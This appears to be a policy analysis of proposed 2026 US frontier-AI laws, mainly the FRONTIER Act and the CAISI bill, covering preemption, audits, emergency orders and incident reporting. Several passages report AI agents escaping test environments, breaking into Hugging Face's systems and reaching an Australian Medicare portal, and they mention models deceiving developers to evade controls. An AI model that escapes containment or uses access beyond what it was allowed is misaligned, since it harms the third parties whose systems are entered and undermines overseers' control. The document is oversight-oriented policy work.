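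The bipartisan AI draft's three-year preemption of state laws drew the most criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the preemption, which they expected technology companies to "weaponize" in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition among industry, civil society and labour groups.

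Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, seven weeks after releasing the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They dropped the draft's workforce and research sections, its whistleblower protections and its provisions on CAISI, leaving a regulatory system for developers. A new Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary without a Senate vote, would run it.

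The duties increase with a developer's size:

- Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also register with Commerce, publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and follow it. An outside auditor must check every year that it has done so. Every three months it must send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years.
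- A very large developer must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary, which reports at least twice a year. This applies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The revenue threshold for large developers is $50 million, a tenth of California's $500 million, so the bill would cover a well-funded company that has spent heavily on training but sells little.

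### What the auditors would judge

The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verification organization decides whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which is harder.

Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance that it contributes to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would object to a company taking a 1 percent chance of such a disaster, and nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk. The Under Secretary could narrow auditors' discretion by regulation, and the standard's effect would depend heavily on those rules.

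Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as companies do with financial auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, the Under Secretary would write rules to keep verifiers independent. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

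But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness. Few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this protection would leave the Under Secretary as the only real check on quality.

Reaction to the bill was warmer than to the draft. In a statement posted on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI developers, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". Americans for Responsible Innovation was more guarded, titling its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

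### Two gaps in the duties

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the bill from burdening harmless models. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold within a few years, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The CAISI bill avoids this problem by defining frontier systems by their capabilities.

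The bill would also require developers to report a "loss of control" without defining the term. AI agents escaped from their test environments at more than one company in 2026, and it is unclear whether each escape would have counted. The June draft had a wider category, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which would have covered most of the escapes. The FRONTIER Act replaced it with a narrower category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

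### The emergency order

Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 executive order gave officials power to stop a model. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed the Secretary's order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

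The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too close. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer would have until 11 March to ask the department for a hearing.
2. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide.
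3. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order by then. A final order needs written findings.
4. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days without a judge looking at the evidence, and if the Secretary let the order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling. The delay is serious because a rival may release a better model in the meantime. The bill limits abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

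Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, a president could not use emergency economic powers to do this unless Congress passed a law that expressly referred to section 8. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include informal pressure, such as a threat to cancel a company's contracts.

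The bill could conflict with the CAISI bill. Suppose both became law as written, and a developer's voluntary tests at CAISI suggested that its model could help someone make a pathogen. The CAISI bill would bar every federal agency from using information the developer had supplied to regulate the related activity, so the Secretary might be unable to base an emergency order on the best evidence the government had. Adding an exception for section 8 to either bill would solve this.

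### Which state laws would go

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors had in mind. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, since it is not in any of the three restricted areas.

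This covers fewer subjects than the June draft did, but it would last indefinitely instead of three years. The wording also creates several problems.

California could argue that its obligations are not "new", because SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The sponsors evidently meant to displace SB 53, but a judge who kept to the text might accept that argument.

The preemption clause also covers more companies than the duties do, because it protects any company that builds an AI model, whatever the model's size. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, so the maker of a similar model would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could require it to disclose how it manages the risk of misuse. Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold for biological models.

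The bill would also leave a timing gap. Preemption would begin the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rule that day, and the federal equivalent would start a year later. Verification would start later still, a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organization able to do it.

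### Trahan's November rewrite

On 19 November, two weeks after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill without its full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the main change would make the federal rules a floor. They would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revised bill would expand incident reporting. The bill would also set disclosure and audit rules for developers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI with little human work. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

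A federal floor can be hard to apply because a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, so the federal 72-hour deadline would replace that. New York also requires reports within 72 hours, but its maximum penalty for violations after the first is $3 million, while the federal bill's is $1 million for each day of a violation. New York's maximum is therefore higher for a one-day violation but lower for a week-long one. Courts would have to decide such questions unless the final text named an official to do so.

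### Other proposals

Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young reintroduced their Future of AI Innovation Act, whose 2024 version would have established the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in law. In October Cantwell also published a framework for AI legislation. The framework matters more since the election because Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, is in line to lead the committee. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had criticized the June order for being voluntary, has a bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

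Anthropic drafted its own bill, under which only a court could halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary acts first and a judge reviews the decision weeks later. Anthropic's version would better protect developers from a Secretary who wanted to punish a company or help its rival. It need not be slow, since judges can issue temporary orders within a day when they have to. But the government would have to convince a judge with no technical background, perhaps using classified evidence, before it could halt a model. Anthropic also has an interest in which procedure Congress chooses, since either would apply to the kind of model it builds.

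### Preemption

Preemption has blocked agreement more than any other issue. AI companies want it more than anything else from a federal law, but many state officials and Democrats will not accept it.

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December that differing state rules impose costs on companies, especially small ones (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group assumes would come from faster AI adoption, so the figure is not good evidence. The cost to small firms is also a weak argument for this bill, because the state laws it would displace put their heaviest duties on very large developers.

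Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. (Keith attributes the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft.)

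Fiefia could accept a deal, because the FRONTIER Act mostly preempts what he would hand over to the federal government. But many Republicans share his dislike of a general freeze on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. That moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange, so the vote is weaker evidence of how senators would treat a bill that does.

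### The White House

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FRONTIER Act would create a national standard, but its licensed verifiers, minimum requirements and power to halt models make it hard to describe as minimally burdensome.

The administration's dispute with Fiefia is a rough guide to how it might respond to the FRONTIER Act. He proposed a Utah law with the same 10^26 threshold that would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February a White House office told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate. Its duties were lighter than the FRONTIER Act's, but the White House may have objected mainly to a state imposing them.

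The administration also needs a statute less than it appears to. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power, and it is probably right that a policy statement cannot displace state law. But pressure has already changed or stopped state laws without a ruling, so the White House has less reason to concede much for an act of Congress. Connecticut's governor still signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections, which shows that the pressure has limits.

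### Money

Even if Congress settled preemption, it would have to pay for the new offices. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of the registration system. The office would also have to write at least three sets of rules within 180 days, license verifiers, read incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. Congress could legally fund the office without a stated figure, but the appropriations committees would have no number to work from.

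The June draft had handled funding better. It authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI spend the fees it collected from developers and verifiers without an appropriation from Congress, as the CFPB can with its money from the Federal Reserve.

### The floor and the defence bill

In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, so the House had evidently not voted on it by then. The CAISI bill was ready for the floor after June, but there is no sign that House leaders scheduled it.

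That left the annual defence bill, which Congress had used for AI laws in 2020 and 2022. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had filed an amendment on cooperation against "AI security risks", according to the Congressional Record. Its definitions suggest that it would let companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. The Senate had not taken it up.

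By late November, the fight over AI in the defence bill was about chips. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add stricter limits on chip exports to China, with support from House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. None of the provisions they list would put CAISI into law or impose duties on developers.

Negotiators could still have added the CAISI bill in December. But they usually need consent from the leaders of the relevant committees, and Ted Cruz, who helped keep AISI out of the 2024 defence bill, now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

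### The votes after the election

By Lau and colleagues' count on 1 December, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They can therefore pass Trahan's revised bill in the House without Republican votes.

In the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need. Four Republicans might support a law for CAISI, and perhaps a FRONTIER Act with full preemption. Trahan's rewrite lets stricter state laws stand, which makes it easier to pass in the House but gives Senate Republicans much less reason to vote for it.

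To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need the votes of 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The House figure could fall to 28 because the count leaves three seats unassigned. Only three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and they sponsored the version with full preemption.

A veto is easier to overcome when the AI provisions are part of a bill that both parties need, as the National AI Initiative Act was in 2021. Democrats could try to attach the FRONTIER Act to the next defence bill, due at the end of 2027, but they would need Republican help to get it through the negotiations. If Cruz remains the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, he will be able to object, as he was in 2024.

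Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act already falls under two House committees. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to help write bills, though a caucus cannot send bills to the floor.

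A law for CAISI is the most likely result before 2029, probably with more money than Obernolte's $20 million and no power over companies. Binding duties on developers would need either a compromise on preemption that Trump would sign or an incident serious enough to make 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators vote with the Democrats.

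## What a statute would change about responsibility for catastrophic risk

People who want "statutory authority" for federal work on frontier AI can mean different things by it. Some want a duty to outlast the president who created it. Some want an official to have the power to make a company report an incident or halt a model. Others want one named office to be responsible for the outcome. Congress can provide any of these without the others.

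### Permanence, power and assignment

Three federal AI policies show that power over companies, clear responsibility and durability can exist without one another. The 2023 order let BIS demand information from developers, but Biden assigned nobody to decide what to do with the answers, and the next president revoked the order on his own authority. The AI in Government Act of 2020 made OMB responsible for guidance on federal AI use, and that duty outlasted two changes of president. But nobody could force OMB to act, and it missed the deadline by more than two years. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a named leader, Jay Clayton, whom Congress can question about frontier AI as a whole. But the Force gives him no power over companies, and Trump can disband it at any time.

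Assigning responsibility is the hardest of these to write into law because the statute has to do more than name an office. To make the office accountable for an outcome, the statute must require it to make a decision by a set date and explain that decision to someone who can object. Otherwise, an official can ignore a report without breaking the law.

A statute could assign responsibility and still divide the tasks among agencies, as aviation law does. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board must investigate the cause, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration can, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. After a crash, Congress knows to ask the board about the cause and the FAA about why the planes kept flying.

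### One break-in under five sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, as an agent that can run commands on its own. On 1 March the developer discovers that the agent has broken into another company's computers. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small, but the developer does not yet know why it happened or whether it will happen again.

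Some laws apply regardless of AI policy. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime, although prosecutors have to prove intent. The victim can sue, and may have to notify people whose data leaked. These laws determine blame and compensation for the break-in, but they do not require an AI developer to tell anyone that its model is dangerous.

| | Developer must tell | Must act | Can compel | Answers to Congress | A new president could undo |
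|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | BIS, if its questions covered the incident | Nobody | BIS, for information only | Nobody for the risk as a whole | Everything, by signature |
| Gap of 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | BIS, for information, if it chose to ask | Nobody for the risk as a whole | The voluntary agreements |
| 2026 order | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody under the order | Treasury, NSA and CISA, each for its own part | Everything, by signature |
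| H.R. 9363 (the CAISI bill) | Nobody | CAISI, which must assess AI security flaws | Nobody | Commerce Secretary, once a year | CAISI's director and priorities |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours | Under Secretary, who must review the report | Commerce Secretary can halt a model in an emergency; attorney general can sue | Commerce Secretary, if he issues an order | The officials, their rules and how strictly they enforce them |

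Biden's 2023 order required developers to report the results of red-team tests, but not accidents. BIS would have heard about the break-in only if the company counted it as a test result or BIS asked. Under the quarterly system that BIS proposed in 2024, the company would have sent its next notice in April and then had 30 days to answer follow-up questions, so officials would probably have read about the incident in late May.

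After the revocation in 2025, the company could have kept the matter to itself. A developer with an agreement might have told AISI (renamed CAISI in June) and asked for help testing the model. For most of the year, BIS could still have demanded an explanation under the Defense Production Act, but no one had directed it to do so.

The framework in Trump's 2026 order covers models that a developer is about to share with trusted partners, so a break-in during internal testing falls outside it. The order may even discourage developers from reporting one. As published in the Federal Register, it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecutions that include "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". A developer that reported its own agent would be giving evidence to prosecutors who had been told to pursue such cases, and the order offers no protection in return. By contrast, a pilot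 who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, because aviation regulators want the information more than the fine.

**The CAISI bill.** The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went before the committee in June, would not require anyone to report an incident. CAISI's director would have to assess security flaws that result from AI systems, but the bill sets no deadline for an assessment and gives the director no way to get the facts from an unwilling company. The Commerce Secretary would report to two committees every year on CAISI's budget, goals, staff shortages and new AI capabilities that could affect national security. That last item might cover the break-in, if CAISI knew about it.

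A developer might have a self-interested reason to give CAISI information. The bill would stop any government, including a state, from using that information to regulate the related activity. California could presumably still act on what it found out for itself, but a company that went to CAISI first could argue that the state had to ignore what the company had told CAISI.

The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House printed it in July, sets the only firm deadline of the five. If the break-in counted as a "loss of control", which the bill does not define, the developer would have until 4 March to report to the new Under Secretary. None of the bill's other categories fits easily, because the agent did not touch the model's weights, the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and nothing suggests that the model deceived its developer.

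The Under Secretary would then have to review the report. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could also order an assessment by an outside verifier, which the bill specifically allows after a critical safety incident. Only the Commerce Secretary could halt the model, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing the Under Secretary's agreement. To do so, the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One minor break-in might not show that.

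The bill gives the Secretary power but does not hold him accountable for failing to use it. He "may" issue an emergency order, but nothing requires him to decide whether to. If he issues one, he must send it to four congressional committees with his reasons within three days, but he need not explain to Congress why he did not issue one. The Under Secretary's yearly summary of incidents would start in January 2028, with the details anonymized and combined.

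A new president could not cancel the 72-hour rule, but could choose a Secretary who never used the emergency power. The sponsors let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers themselves, which would give the duty some protection under an administration that did not want to enforce it. However, states would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. An unsympathetic Under Secretary who took office before those regulations existed could decline to write them, and states might then be unable to opt in.

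### The incidents of summer 2026

Two real cases that summer resembled the scenario. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face publicly announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

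No federal AI law required OpenAI to tell an agency, then or later. The company may well have called the FBI or CISA, but it could choose whom to tell and when. California's SB 53 was in force, but it treats a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test qualifies for the exception.

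The European Union may have had the best legal claim to a report, and it had a stronger one than any US federal agency. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has signed the accompanying code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due on 25 July. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model still in testing, and the incident would also have to meet the legal definition of "serious incident".

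Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July, if the break-in counted. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a narrower bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. Developers would have seven days after discovering an incident, and Commerce would have to tell Congress about the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS, a business news site relaying a Reuters report. On that timetable, Commerce would have known by 27 July and Congress perhaps by 29 July.

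Both deadlines count from discovery, so neither would have helped in the nine days after the attack began, before OpenAI realized it was responsible. Better monitoring might have helped, and the FRONTIER Act addresses monitoring indirectly by requiring large developers to publish how they identify incidents and to comply with what they publish.

Members of Congress had to ask for information by letter. House Democrats asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but as the minority party they could not arrange this without Speaker Mike Johnson. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, two days after the Democrats' deadline.

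In the other case, an AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian privacy law puts the duty to notify on the organization that holds the personal data, here the Australian government. No US federal AI law required anyone to tell Australian officials about the access.

The FRONTIER Act would not change that. A developer would report to Commerce, where the Under Secretary would have to limit the report to staff with "a specific need to know". The bill has no provision for warning the country whose systems a model had entered. The CAISI bill goes slightly further, letting the director share information with similar institutes in countries that are not adversaries, such as the one Australia announced in November 2025 that it would set up. But the director would not have to share anything, and would know only what the developer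 had volunteered.

### The case for putting duties in law

Voluntary reporting is least reliable for the most alarming incidents, because companies have the strongest reason to stay quiet about them. A company may be weeks from a product launch or trying to raise money, and it knows that a rival with a similar problem might say nothing. A legal duty to report removes the disadvantage of being honest. Drug companies, for example, must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, even if the news hurts sales.

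Daniel Ho, who helped write the 2022 Stanford audit of federal AI policy, has argued for something similar in AI. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quoted him in October 2025 as saying that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". He wanted lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting, so that the government could learn about the technology and respond when something went wrong. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument because the model was still in testing, so a check before release would have come too late.

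One objection to a statute is that Congress writes rules too slowly to keep up with technology. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is open to this objection because the Under Secretary could not lower it. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the duty in law and leaving the technical definitions to an agency, as the CAISI bill does.

Another objection is that companies will follow their lawyers' advice and report as little as possible, which is a real risk when a report can lead to a fine or a prosecution. A statute can protect companies that report promptly. An executive order can do so much less effectively, because a president cannot bind the courts or a successor's prosecutors. Neither the CAISI bill nor the FRONTIER Act gives developers the kind of protection that pilots have, and it would be useful to add it.

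### The administration's case

Trump's officials prefer orders and agreements partly because they think regulation slows the industry. In the 2026 order, Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Some Republicans in Congress raised the same worry about the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The better argument for executive orders is speed. Trump signed his order about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had still not reached a vote in early December. An order is also easier to correct. If the 30-day period for government access turns out to be too short, Trump can change it quickly, but fixing a mistake in a statute may take 60 Senate votes. Companies may also be more open with officials who cannot fine them.

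One objection to relying on executive policy is that a president can revoke it quickly, as happened with the 2023 order. The administration can reply that its methods have produced results, since six large companies signed the September accord and by December had agreed to dates for hiring outside auditors. That reply is reasonable for those six companies, but it doesn't address developers that signed nothing.

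Supporters of legislation can also say that a statute need not be rigid, because agencies can update the details. The administration can reasonably reply that the FRONTIER Act would put each regulation through public notice and comment, which takes time. BIS never finished the reporting rule it proposed in 2024.

The argument from speed is strong for technical thresholds, which go out of date, but weak for the basic duty to report. A rule that a developer must tell the government when its model breaks into someone else's computers would not need revising every year. The Hugging Face attack began less than six weeks after Trump signed his order, which set no procedure for such an attack.

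### The case against a weak law

A third group would welcome a statute but worries about the one Congress is most likely to pass. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose committee leaders who would reject voluntary pledges and support mandatory rules. The groups also opposed any federal law that would displace stronger state protections.

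The CAISI bill, which provides no enforcement power and little money, is a good example of what worries them. The House Science Committee's companion proposal, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST collect voluntary reports of AI flaws. If Congress passed both, members could tell voters they had dealt with AI safety, but a company in the position described above would still not have to tell anyone.

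Even the authorized money might not arrive. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, says agencies are withholding funds Congress told them to spend. She wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent" (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

A law for CAISI would not settle which agency would lead on catastrophic risk. Treasury, the NSA and CISA would still run the voluntary framework under the 2026 order, so the government would have two separate arrangements for testing the same model. The bill would only permit the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should move, become a separate agency or have more authority. A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead give the main role to the Energy Department.

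Giving Commerce the power to halt a model is debatable, because part of its job is to promote American business. Jeffries has also promised an inquiry into what he called "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce" in connection with the chipmaker Nvidia (statement collected in Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Whatever the inquiry finds, many Democrats will hesitate to give Lutnick discretion over which AI models can operate.

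Supporters of the CAISI bill can answer that a weak law is a start. CAISI would have a legal mission, a yearly report to Congress and a right to take part in White House discussions, and a later Congress could add powers to an existing office. Congress did something similar with the Clean Air Act, which gave the federal government a modest role in 1963 and became a system of enforceable national standards in 1970.

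The worry also has precedent. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which set such demanding conditions for regulation that a court threw out most of a federal asbestos ban in 1991. Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016.

Whether a weak law improves probably depends on whether something forces Congress to return to it. The CAISI bill would expire after five years, so it is less likely to leave a weak arrangement in place permanently, although Congress could let the office lapse. That risk is greater under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Its limits on state laws have no end date, so states could not fill the gap if its federal duties proved weak. Trahan's November rewrite would largely remove that problem by letting stricter state laws stand.

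Congress could also close much of the gap in responsibility without creating a large new agency. It could add Moran's reporting duty to the CAISI bill and require a named official to decide, within a fixed number of days, what to do about each serious report. The official would have to explain each decision to Congress, including any decision to do nothing. Companies would probably oppose the reporting duty more than the decision rule, which would bind only officials.

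### Divided responsibility in Congress

Responsibility for AI is divided among congressional committees too. According to LegiScan, the House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Under the bill, notices of emergency orders would go to House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce and the two Judiciary Committees, but not to House Science. CAISI's yearly report would go to House Science and Senate Commerce.

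The agencies named in the 2026 order are overseen by additional committees. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, the homeland security committees oversee CISA, and the tax and banking committees oversee the Treasury. Each can question its agency about that agency's part of the testing framework, but none is responsible for the whole framework. A member who wanted to know why the government had missed a dangerous model might need hearings before three or four committees.

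The Senate is better placed than the House because its Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell is expected to chair, would receive CAISI's reports and notices of emergency orders. The new chairs will also have more powers than House Democrats had in August. A chair can usually issue subpoenas and decides which bills reach a vote, but cannot make the administration comply (The Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026).

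One solution would be a select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails on AI quickly. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues for a panel of both chambers, mainly because of the danger from AI systems that automate AI research.

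Incoming committee leaders were reported in November to be resisting a select committee. They want to keep their own authority, but they also have a point, because the standing committees already have expert staff and can send bills to the floor, whereas many select committees can only investigate and recommend. A select committee with only those powers would give companies and officials another place to testify without making anyone responsible for writing the law.

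The House solved this problem in 2002 by having a temporary nine-member committee combine the standing committees' proposals for a Department of Homeland Security into one bill, which the House passed about five weeks after creating the committee. But oversight of the new department remained divided. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it recommended a single point of oversight in each chamber. The House made its homeland security committee permanent the next year, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction over the department.

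Party leaders will have to decide soon whether to create an AI panel or name a lead committee. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) notes that the rules package the House adopts in January will reflect its decisions on select committees. Each standing committee will then submit an oversight plan. If leaders do neither, several of those plans will probably include frontier AI, and the chairs will have to settle among themselves who calls Clayton to testify first.
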